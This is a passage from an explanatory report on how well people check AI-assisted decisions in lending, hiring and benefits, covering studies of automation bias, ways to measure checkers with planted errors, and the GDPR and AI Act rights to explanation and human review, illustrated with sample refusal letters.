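Yet even this weak influence changed who was at a disadvantage. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system, participants favoured neither gender, and with the generic system they favoured men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices to the same extent with or without AI.

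Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. These professionals rejected much of the advice they received but did not specifically reject the discriminatory advice, so being sceptical of an AI system does not necessarily make someone good at overseeing it.

One weakness of the experiment is that participants had a financial reason to follow the generic system, which was slightly more accurate than the fair one. The design is realistic, because a bank that pays bonuses for repaid loans creates a similar incentive, but it does not show how well the same people would have done if they had been told to look for discrimination. In later interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

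### Choosing candidates in a laboratory and at a job portal

In the US study *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When its recommendations were moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's.

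Previous hiring experience did not help, and even participants who considered the recommendations poor often followed them. No single choice was a mistake, because the candidates were equally good and a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them. The discrimination becomes visible only across many choices, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time would be unlikely to notice it.

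Results from a real workplace are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a system recommended a list of CVs from the portal's database. Recruiters could look at the list and then search for more candidates themselves, or search without looking at it. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

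| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.876 |

The recruiters corrected part of the system's bias, and those who used the system did better than those who skipped it. Their selections also moved closer to parity as they examined candidates more closely. Among candidates from the list, the ratio was 0.650 for CVs that appeared on their screens, 0.743 for CVs they opened and 0.791 for people they contacted.

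Kaya and Bogers did not assign the jobs at random, so the jobs for which recruiters skipped the list may already have differed from the others. The portal also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, which most employers don't do. A ratio closer to parity does not show that recruiters chose the right people, because Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired. Still, the recruiters were professionals who could run their own searches, and they did more than approve a list.

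### Older experiments

In experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Participants who saw a risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and the score pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. The participants were not judges, but the study was an early sign that a human could make an algorithm's results both less accurate and less fair.

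A 2024 meta-analysis of over 100 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to Wilson and colleagues' paper on humanwashing. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to lose when the AI was better than the person and to gain when the person was better. This fits the idea that a check is useful only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, since a better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that a checker could wrongly change.

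The caseworker experiment shows the same pattern with language models. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 80–93% accurate scored 73%, well above the 49% they would have scored alone but below the chatbot. Such a combination looks good compared with having no AI, but poor compared with letting the chatbot answer by itself.

The newer studies also suggest that automation bias is not the whole problem. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals mostly distrusted the system but still did not act as a safeguard. The Danish recruiters improved on a biased list under ordinary working conditions.

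### Judging first, with enough time and information

Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether she forms her judgement separately from the system or through it. The obvious way to keep her judgement separate is to have her decide before she sees the system's output. Researchers already do this to measure reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, 20 record a person's own judgement first and four show the advice from the start.

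It is less clear how much deciding before seeing the system's recommendation improves decisions. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the recommendations before they searched, and the candidates they found afterwards were the closest to parity. Staff who decide first also have to do the work in full, which is a problem for an office that bought the system to save time. The Dutch data protection authority suggests that staff decide only some cases first, which is a sensible compromise.

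The time available to checkers also matters. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this probably explains why the ratios varied from month to month. In the caseworker experiment, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. If answering with a suggestion takes as long as answering without one, an office that expects to save many hours while still having staff check the system should ask which parts of the check they will skip.

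Human checkers can contribute most when they know something the system doesn't. A caseworker can call an applicant about a missing bank statement, and a recruiter can ask about a gap in a CV. Most experiments exclude this advantage. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the systems and the professionals the same facts about each applicant, so participants could differ from the system only in how they weighed those facts. None of these experiments measures how many more errors people catch with extra information, though access to that information may be the best reason to have a human check at all.

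Explaining an AI system's reasoning does not reliably help people catch its errors. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Some participants also saw analyses written by a language model, but these did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that participants in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. They also mention child welfare experts in the UK who did correct an algorithm's errors.

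### Training, effort and the freedom to disagree

General experience seems to help little. Years in the job were only weakly related to caseworkers' accuracy, and hiring experience made no difference in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In that study, taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, however, so the idea is at most promising.

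Experience with a particular system may be more useful. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who used the list rose over the 27 months, although nobody retrained the system. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned its strengths and weaknesses. Such learning is difficult in many jobs because staff never find out which decisions were wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. An office could also train staff on old cases that the system got wrong, which would at least give them practice in disagreeing with it.

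Small differences in effort can affect how well people check an AI's work more than money does. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A few seconds of extra work were enough to put these participants off because they had no manager to please and no career at stake.

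Requiring written reasons for every override is therefore likely to deter justified overrides too. An office could instead ask for one line of reasoning whichever way the caseworker decides, or let her pass a doubtful file to a colleague with one click. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Staff who fear for their careers will presumably override less as well, but none of these experiments penalised disagreement, so they do not show how many errors go uncorrected because of such fear.

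Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts accepted too much of the AI's output. An employer could consider these attitudes when choosing overseers, and perhaps avoid appointing someone who campaigned to buy the system. But the distrustful professionals in Italy and Germany are a reason not to rely on scepticism alone.

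### Planted errors

An employer can also slip wrong outputs into the queue to see whether staff catch them. It has to mark these cases secretly so that no real person receives a wrong decision. The planted errors might also keep staff alert. According to Gaube and colleagues, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and a checker who sees 200 correct outputs in a row will find it hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong.

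Human checkers may catch fewer errors when the AI system is good. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Planting errors for staff to find is a plausible remedy, but it could also make them suspicious of correct outputs. An office that counts only how many planted errors its staff catch will reward a caseworker who overturns every output.

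### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations know how often their staff overrule the system, because the software records it. Unfortunately, the override rate mixes the errors people catch with the correct outputs they reverse. Suppose three offices each make 1,000 decisions and overrule the system 30 times:

| Office | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Errors after the check |
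|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 3 | 27 | 124 |

All three offices have an override rate of 3%, but office A has a good system and perfect checkers, office B's checkers miss 70 errors, and office C's checkers introduce more errors than they correct. A high override rate isn't better evidence of good checking, since the checker who increased the number of errors from 100 to 115 overruled the system 75 times.

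To tell these offices apart, someone has to find out what the right decisions were. *From Text to Trust* uses two measures that correspond to the condition for a useful check. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong outputs that people accept, or 1 − *c*. Underreliance is the share of its correct outputs that they reject, or *f*. To tell whether its checks meet the condition, an office needs both measures and the system's error rate.

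Planted errors give an estimate of *c*. If staff catch 30 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 22% and 40%, precise enough to show that the check misses most errors. To estimate *f*, the office can have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing either the score or the first decision. The sample must include cases in which the checker agreed with the system, because those cases contain the missed errors. Appeals can't replace this sample because they cover only the cases of people who complain.

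Even experienced staff will not always know the right answer. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between two checkers may also lead to an overestimate of quality when both have seen the same AI suggestion, because they may both have copied the same mistake.

To find out whether its staff rely on the system, an office also needs a record of their judgement from before they saw the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases in which a person's initial view already matched the AI's advice, because agreement alone cannot show reliance. One measure, relative self-reliance, is how often people kept their initial answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Another, relative AI reliance, is how often they changed their answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. A good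 checker scores highly on both, while someone who always follows the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

These measures would reveal discrimination only if the office also broke the results down by group. A team could catch 60% of errors overall, but 80% in men's cases and 40% in women's. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI produce together rather than testing only the AI for bias.

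### From experiments to offices

Many well-known findings on automation bias come from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, and the evidence is much weaker for experts doing their own kind of task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the studies that found none had experts doing a task like their real work. Several of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

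This is a good reason not to assume that a judge or a doctor will behave like a survey participant. But wrong suggestions still misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had four years of experience on average and were answering questions from their own field. Only about half of the questions resembled their everyday cases, so they were partly outside their expertise. However, an office may be most likely to want AI advice for unfamiliar cases.

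Laboratory studies can underestimate how well people catch errors at work, where they can open the file, ask a colleague or phone the applicant, and may have to explain their decisions afterwards. Studies can also overestimate it, because participants know they are being studied, usually see more errors in an hour than a caseworker with a good system would see in a week, and don't have hundreds of other files to finish by a deadline.

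Staff may also use a system less outside an experiment. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial in which caseworkers in Los Angeles could use the chatbot in their real work. Their use tended to decline over time, despite the large gains in accuracy in the experiment.

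## What people must be told before they can challenge a decision

An applicant cannot point out that an unpaid debt belongs to another woman with the same name unless she knows that the debt is in her file and was counted against her. The GDPR and the AI Act both entitle people to information about decisions, but the two laws cover different decisions, and people have to ask for the most useful information.

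### Notice, general description and individual explanation

The bank that refused the €8,000 loan could give the applicant a notice that software scores applications. It could also give her a general description of how the scoring works, for example that it takes into account income, existing debts and repayment history. Or it could give her an individual explanation: her score was 540, the cut-off is 580, and an unpaid debt of €1,450 lowered her score by 70 points.

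Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because it has mistaken another woman's debt for hers. Only an explanation of the decision in her case would lead her to the error. A general description saying that repayment history counts would make her think of her own, which is spotless. The general description helps with errors in the rules themselves. If the bank scored people by postcode, she could object to that without knowing her own score. A notice that a program made the decision tells her only that there is something to ask about, but she needs it because a refusal letter can look the same when an employee decides.

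Even a complete explanation of one decision can leave some errors hidden, such as discrimination, which often becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people find it hard to judge whether an opaque system has discriminated against them. The AI Act gives public bodies part of the job of checking for discrimination. Under Article 77, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, an equality body can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

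### Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR

Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from a person directly, for instance through the bank's application form. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Both require the organisation to tell her, without waiting for a request, if it makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of these decisions for her. The information is due when the organisation collects the data from her, or normally within a month if the data come from someone else. When she fills in the form, nobody has scored her yet, so the bank can only describe the system in general terms.

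Article 15 gives her the same information on request, together with a copy of her data. The organisation normally has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex. She can ask after the refusal, so the answer can deal with her case. Sometimes the copy is enough, because she sees the €1,450 debt and knows it isn't hers. But a credit file may have dozens of entries, and without an explanation she may not realise which one affected the decision.

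The duty to explain the logic behind a decision applies "at least" to solely automated decisions. The Amsterdam court limited the duty to those decisions, while the Austrian data protection authority extended it to other decisions. The right to a copy of one's data has no such limit. A housing benefit applicant can therefore ask for her data even if a caseworker made the decision, and the data should include her risk score, unless the law restricts access.

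### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment of CK. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information could not have helped her understand why anyone doubted that she could pay €10 a month.

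After CK won, the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the operator had refused her a contract because of a bad assessment. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

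The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its answer.

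The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, including which of her data the agency used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the agency cannot just send a formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complex. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

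Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because only recital 71 mentions one and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice of the EU derived the right from Article 15, mainly because people need to understand a decision before they can effectively express a view on it or contest it under Article 22(3).

The judgment helps people who want to understand an answer more than it helps people who distrust it. With the expert's list, CK or someone she hired could have recalculated her score. A short explanation in plain language suits most people better, though an agency could write one that is clear but wrong. The court partly addressed this by holding that CK can obtain the profile the agency actually used and an explanation of any difference between the two results. If she still doubts the answer, she needs an authority or a court to examine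 the system.

An authority or court also becomes involved when an organisation invokes a trade secret. EU law defines this as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A scoring formula can easily qualify, but the organisation may not decide by itself how much to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and may let the person see all or part of it. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. SCHUFA could therefore no longer decide alone to withhold its factors and weights, as it had done with OQ.

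CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after CK's first court victory. Few people would persist that long, so the judgment will probably most help people who can now quote it in their first letter.

### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to inform people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. The duty covers Annex III systems that make decisions about people or help make them, so it applies even when a caseworker reads the whole file and weighs the system's score. It does not require deployers to say what the system concluded or how to object. Separate rules on information apply to law enforcement.

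A person who wants to know more can use Article 86, which gives her a right to an explanation from the deployer if:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects her similarly significantly
- she considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights

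The last condition depends on her own view, so a deployer should not be able to refuse just because it thinks the decision did her no harm.

Under Article 86, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The office that handled the taxi driver's housing benefit claim might write that a high fraud-risk score led a caseworker to ask for his bank statements, and that the caseworker refused the claim because of an undeclared payment of €1,900. He can answer that the money was a loan from his sister. He may not learn why his score was high, because Article 86 mentions the system's role but not its logic. But if the office had refused him because of the score alone, it could hardly explain the main elements of the decision without explaining the score.

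Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people will usually rely on the GDPR after a solely automated decision. EU or national law can also make exceptions to it. The right also does not apply if a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, and the person affected has no say in that assessment.

Article 86 requires the office to explain its refusal, but not to reconsider it. If the taxi driver replies the same day with a letter from his sister, Article 86 does not oblige anyone to read it. Under Article 85 he can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority uses complaints to supervise the market and does not have to decide whether he should receive housing benefit. To get the decision changed, he needs a right to reconsideration from another law. If he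 has one, he can use the explanation to work out what to contest.

| Provision | Decisions covered | When the person receives the information | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 GDPR | Solely automated, with significant effects | When the organisation collects the data, or soon after it obtains them | That it makes such decisions, their logic and likely consequences |
| Article 15 GDPR | The same for the logic, but any processing for the data | On request | Her data and an explanation of how the system used them |
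| Article 26(11) AI Act | Those that an Annex III system makes or assists | Without a request, at no specified time | That she is subject to the system's use |
| Article 86 AI Act | Significant ones based on an Annex III system's output, except critical infrastructure | On request, with no set deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A deployer that breaches Article 26(11) risks the same fine as for breaching its other duties under Article 26. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of provisions that carry fines, so the penalty for breaching it generally depends on national law. However, the amended text on EUR-Lex lets the Commission's AI Office fine the deployers it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

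### Whether Article 86 already applies

The 2026 amendments postponed Article 26(11), among other rules, to December 2027, so deployers do not yet have to give notice under it. Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose starting date the amendments did not change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still start on 2 August 2026. Before the amendments, the Sozialministerium's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the website of Austria's social ministry, also gave that as the expected start date for most of the remaining provisions. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

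It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. Article 111(2) is a further obstacle because it exempts operators of older systems from "this Regulation", not just from its high-risk chapter. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today predates December 2027.

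A court might read the exception more narrowly. The explanatory recital is about giving providers time and sparing them extra requirements and certification, and it does not mention an affected person's right to an explanation. But the wording of the article favours the deployer. If the exception covers Article 86 and protects a private employer's hiring software, a candidate whom that employer rejects in 2029 would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Anyone who wants an explanation now should ask for it under Article 15 of the GDPR, and can safely mention Article 86 in the same letter.

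### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that an agency could explain how far a change in someone's data would have led to a different result. This resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had earned €2,900 a month instead of €2,600, we would have approved your loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for such explanations in 2017 as a way to help people contest decisions and to meet the GDPR's requirements.

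A counterfactual is short and requires no mathematics. It reveals little about the model, so it avoids most disputes over trade secrets. It can also expose an error immediately. If the bank had written "Without the unpaid debt of €1,450, we would have approved your loan", the applicant would have known what was wrong.

But many changes could reverse the same refusal, and the bank chooses which one to mention. Even with the debt on file, a higher income might have been enough. A letter that mentioned only income would be true, but it would lead her to look for a better-paid job when she should be getting the debt removed.

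In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse assumes that the decision was right and tells people how to qualify next time. Contestability starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong and requires evidence for overturning it. Researchers have done much more work on recourse, and organisations have little incentive to give people evidence against the organisation's decisions.

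Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the organisation's own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold *τ*, say 90%. If *x* stands for the true facts about an applicant and *p* for the real probability of repayment among people with those facts, the bank should lend if:

*p*(*x*) > *τ*

The bank knows neither for certain. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the facts in its file, *x̃*, so it actually lends if:

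*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

The decision can be wrong because the file is wrong, the model is wrong, or both. If an applicant's real probability of repaying is 94%, but another woman's debt in her file lowers the estimate to 85%, the bank breaks its own rule by refusing her. An applicant with a real probability of 80% might also have repaid, but the bank followed its rule when it refused him, and he can hardly prove that he would have repaid a loan he never received.

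Common explanations rarely show that a particular decision was wrong in this sense. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that €10 more income a month would have changed the result. She may object that €10 cannot separate good borrowers from bad ones, but perhaps the bank should have refused both her and a man who earns €10 more. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such an explanation can reveal an error among cases like hers without showing that her refusal was the error. They reach a similar conclusion about LIME, a method that estimates how each factor raises or lowers the result around a particular case. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the model is probably faulty, but she may still be a bad risk.

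Under one proposal, three kinds of evidence should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision. The first is incorrect data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. The second is a fact that the model did not consider but that outweighs the ones it did. For example, a student accused of cheating on the basis of detection software might have dated drafts of her essay. The third is predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models give conflicting predictions for the same person.

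### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose a bank tests two credit models on 1,000 past borrowers, and each is wrong about 100 of them. Both are wrong about the same 60 people, and each is wrong about 40 others whom the other model gets right, so they give opposite answers for 80 borrowers. If the bank has no other reason to prefer one model, its choice between them is arbitrary for any applicant they disagree about.

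If the bank's evidence supports the opposite prediction equally well, there is good reason to doubt a refusal, but weaker reason to grant the loan. If the bank had to approve everyone whom any one of ten good models would approve, it would lend to people whom the other nine rated as bad risks, in effect lowering its threshold. A more moderate rule would require an employee to examine these cases before the refusal takes effect.

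The applicant can't produce this evidence herself, because she would need the bank's training data and the skill to build rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence they describe. That is clear for incorrect data, which a person can find through Article 15 and have corrected under Article 16. It is less clear for rival models, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment concerns the procedure "actually applied", and the bank never applied the models it rejected.

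The criticism of counterfactuals is strongest when an organisation provides only a counterfactual. Incorrect data is among the best grounds for a challenge, and a counterfactual can help a person find errors if she also receives the data and can check it. She is better placed to spot such errors than the participants in the experiments on human checkers, because she knows her own circumstances.

### Two versions of a refusal notice

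Here is a notice that the applicant for the €8,000 loan could not challenge:

> Thank you for your application. We have carefully assessed it using a range of information and modern technology. Unfortunately, you do not currently meet our lending criteria. For reasons of confidentiality, we cannot provide details of our assessment.

The bank could have written this instead:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. Our scoring software made this decision, and no employee examined it first. Your score was 540, and we require at least 580. The software used these facts: your net income of €2,600 a month, from your application; your loan repayments of €310 a month, from your current account; and an unpaid debt of €1,450 to a phone company, registered in June 2025, from a credit agency whose address is below. The unpaid debt lowered your score the most. Without it, your score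 would have been 610, and we would have approved the loan. If any of these facts are wrong, or if we should know something else, you can reply to this letter, and an employee with the authority to change the decision will look at your application again. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

She could answer the first letter only by saying that she disagrees, which would give a reviewer nothing to investigate. The second letter would let her reply that she has never been a customer of that phone company. Because that letter also gives the source of each fact, she could ask the credit agency to correct its records before another bank refuses her for the same reason.

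The GDPR does not clearly require the bank to put all of this in its first letter, since people have to request much of it under Article 15. But the bank would have to prepare most of it anyway if she asked, and including it from the start also helps applicants who don't know they can request it.

The second letter reveals the cut-off and the effect of one debt, but not the formula. Someone who collected several hundred such letters might work out part of the formula, so the bank could object that it is a trade secret. Banks have a better reason to withhold details when they suspect fraud. If a letter explained that three payments from new accounts within a week had triggered an alert, fraudsters could avoid the alert by spreading their payments over a longer period. Even then, the bank could tell the customer which payments to explain without revealing the rule that flagged them.

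## How a person obtains human review of an automated decision

The applicant for the €8,000 loan now knows that another woman's unpaid phone bill lowered her score, and she wants a person to review her application. The GDPR probably entitles her to this because the refusal was fully automated, but it depends on which rule allowed the bank to decide without a human.

### Three grounds for deciding without a human

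Under Article 22(2), an organisation may make a solely automated decision with serious effects if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Banks usually rely on the contract ground, but lawyers disagree about when automation is "necessary" under it. The EU data protection authorities interpret the word narrowly in their guidelines. They do not consider automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A bank with 5,000 loan applications a day can make a similar argument, though a bank with 20 a day would find it harder because two employees could read them all in a morning.

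If a law authorises the decision, as a law on detecting tax evasion may, that law must include safeguards for the people affected. The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply, so a taxpayer has a right to a review only if the law provides one. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards for all three grounds, but it is not binding.

Consent must be freely given as well as explicit. A bank that turns away everyone who won't consent to an automated decision will struggle to show that anyone chose freely. It has a better case if applicants can choose between an instant decision from software and an employee's decision in three days.

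If none of the three grounds applies, the decision is unlawful, and a later review does not make it lawful. The applicant could complain straight away, although asking for a review is probably still the quickest way to get the loan.

For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least three safeguards. The applicant can obtain human intervention, which means that a person looks at her case. She can express her point of view, which lets her add facts. She can also contest the decision by arguing that it is wrong and asking the bank to change it. The ICO notes in its draft guidance that people may in practice use all three at once. The applicant can do this by writing "This debt isn't mine, please have someone look again", and she does not have to cite an article.

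### From the refusal to the bank's reply

Say the bank refuses her on 6 March and receives her email on 10 March. She attaches a letter from the phone company confirming that it has never had a customer with her name and date of birth. She also attaches an old tenancy agreement showing that she lived in another city when the other woman ran up the bill.

The GDPR does not prescribe a form or deadline for such a request. The bank normally has to handle it free of charge. It may ask her to prove her identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is, which would be reasonable in a case where someone has already mistaken one woman for another.

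An employee in the credit department opens the file and compares the credit agency's entry with the application. The names match but the dates of birth don't. He removes the debt, checks her income against her payslips, finds no other problems and approves the loan.

The bank has until 10 April, one month after receiving the request, to tell her what it has done. It can take two more months if the request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her about the extension and explain why by 10 April. A dispute over one debt is hardly complex. If the bank decides to do nothing, it must give her its reasons by the same date and tell her that she can complain to an authority or go to court.

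She should also write to the credit agency, because the bank's review corrects only the bank's file. She can ask the agency to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks the entry. Once the agency corrects the entry, it must normally inform the organisations that received the wrong one.

The law fixes some of these steps and leaves the rest to the bank:

| Step | What the GDPR fixes | What the organisation decides |
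|---|---|---|
| Request | Normally free, and the organisation must make it easy | Whether to offer a form, an email address or a telephone line |
| Evidence | The person can put her point of view | What proof it accepts, and whether anyone speaks to her |
| Review | A human has to intervene | Who reviews, and for how long |
| Effects in the meantime | No general duty to suspend the decision | Whether to suspend it |
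| Result | No duty to decide in her favour | Whether to change the decision, and by what standard |
| Reply | One month, or up to three | How quickly to reply within that time |

The row on effects in the meantime matters most to people who cannot wait. If the applicant needed the money for a car to start a job on 1 April, an approval on 10 April would be correct but too late to help. A driver whose account stays blocked during the review loses income every day. The ICO suggests that, when designing their procedures, organisations consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects of a decision within a certain time, but this does not give the driver a right to keep working.

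Article 22 also does not set a standard of review. The reviewer could ask whether the software applied the bank's rules correctly, or whether he himself would lend to this woman. Both questions lead to the same result if a debt on her record belongs to someone else. But if her corrected score is 575 and the cut-off is 580, the rules require a refusal, while the reviewer might still choose to lend. If he may only check that the rules were applied correctly, he has no real decision to make.

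### What makes a review real

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer, like a checker, needs training and the authority to change the result. Many companies pass complaints to customer service staff who can only apologise, log the call and resend the same letter. If a bank's reviewers can only make recommendations to a credit committee, the committee is the real reviewer, so it should see the applicant's evidence and not just a one-line summary.

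The ICO recommends that the reviewer also have access to all the relevant data and "original facts" that the system used, which in this case means the agency's entry with the date of birth. A reviewer who saw only "negative payment history" would miss the one detail that resolves the case. The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the key points in the decision, and says that if the system evaluated alternatives, the organisation should understand why it did not select them.

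People often request a review because they have new facts. For example, a man may have paid a debt the week before he applied, but the agency has not yet recorded the payment. An employee who reviewed only the original file would not see that he had paid, however carefully they read it. The ICO therefore recommends that organisations require reviewers to consider any evidence the person sends, as well as the data the system used.

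Running the model again on the same data is not a review, because it would give the applicant 540 again and show only that the software is consistent. Running it on corrected data is useful, and raises her score to 610, but this works only for facts the model has a field for. Another applicant may have had a lower income for six months while on parental leave and since returned to full pay. The model averages her income over the year, so it gives her 560 every time. A reviewer has to be able to look at her latest payslip and approve the loan despite the score.

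Ideally, the reviewer should form a view of the case before seeing the score, although the GDPR does not require the bank to hide it.

Language models make it tempting to automate the review as well, because a model can read the applicant's email, compare it with the file and draft a polite refusal in seconds. If an employee sends that draft after only a glance, the bank's review is itself a solely automated decision. The ICO's draft guidance allows for software to help, but recommends that a human assess any reconsideration before the organisation applies it.

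If a person with the power to change the refusal considers her evidence and upholds the refusal, it becomes a human decision. She then has no further rights under Article 22 and cannot use it to demand a second reviewer. If the employee merely pressed "confirm", the bank must still provide the human intervention she asked for.

### Why a spot check is not a review

Because the ICO separates human involvement in a decision from human intervention afterwards, an organisation cannot count one employee's work as both.

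The ICO says that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them. For example, a bank that uses software to refuse 1,000 people a month might have an employee examine a random sample of 50 refusals. This may help the bank find faults in its system, but an applicant whose refusal was in the sample can still ask for a review.

The 20 reviews also do not make the other 980 refusals human decisions, so the bank still needs one of the three grounds for all 1,000.

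A review can still help people who never asked for one. The ICO recommends recording each review and analysing the results, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the system. If five of the 20 reviews uncover debts that belong to someone else with the applicant's name, the other 980 files probably contain more of these errors. The bank could search them for entries whose date of birth does not match the applicant's. Article 22(3) does not require this, but a bank that knew of the fault and ignored it would have trouble defending itself, because the GDPR separately requires controllers to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate.

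### Complaints, courts and compensation

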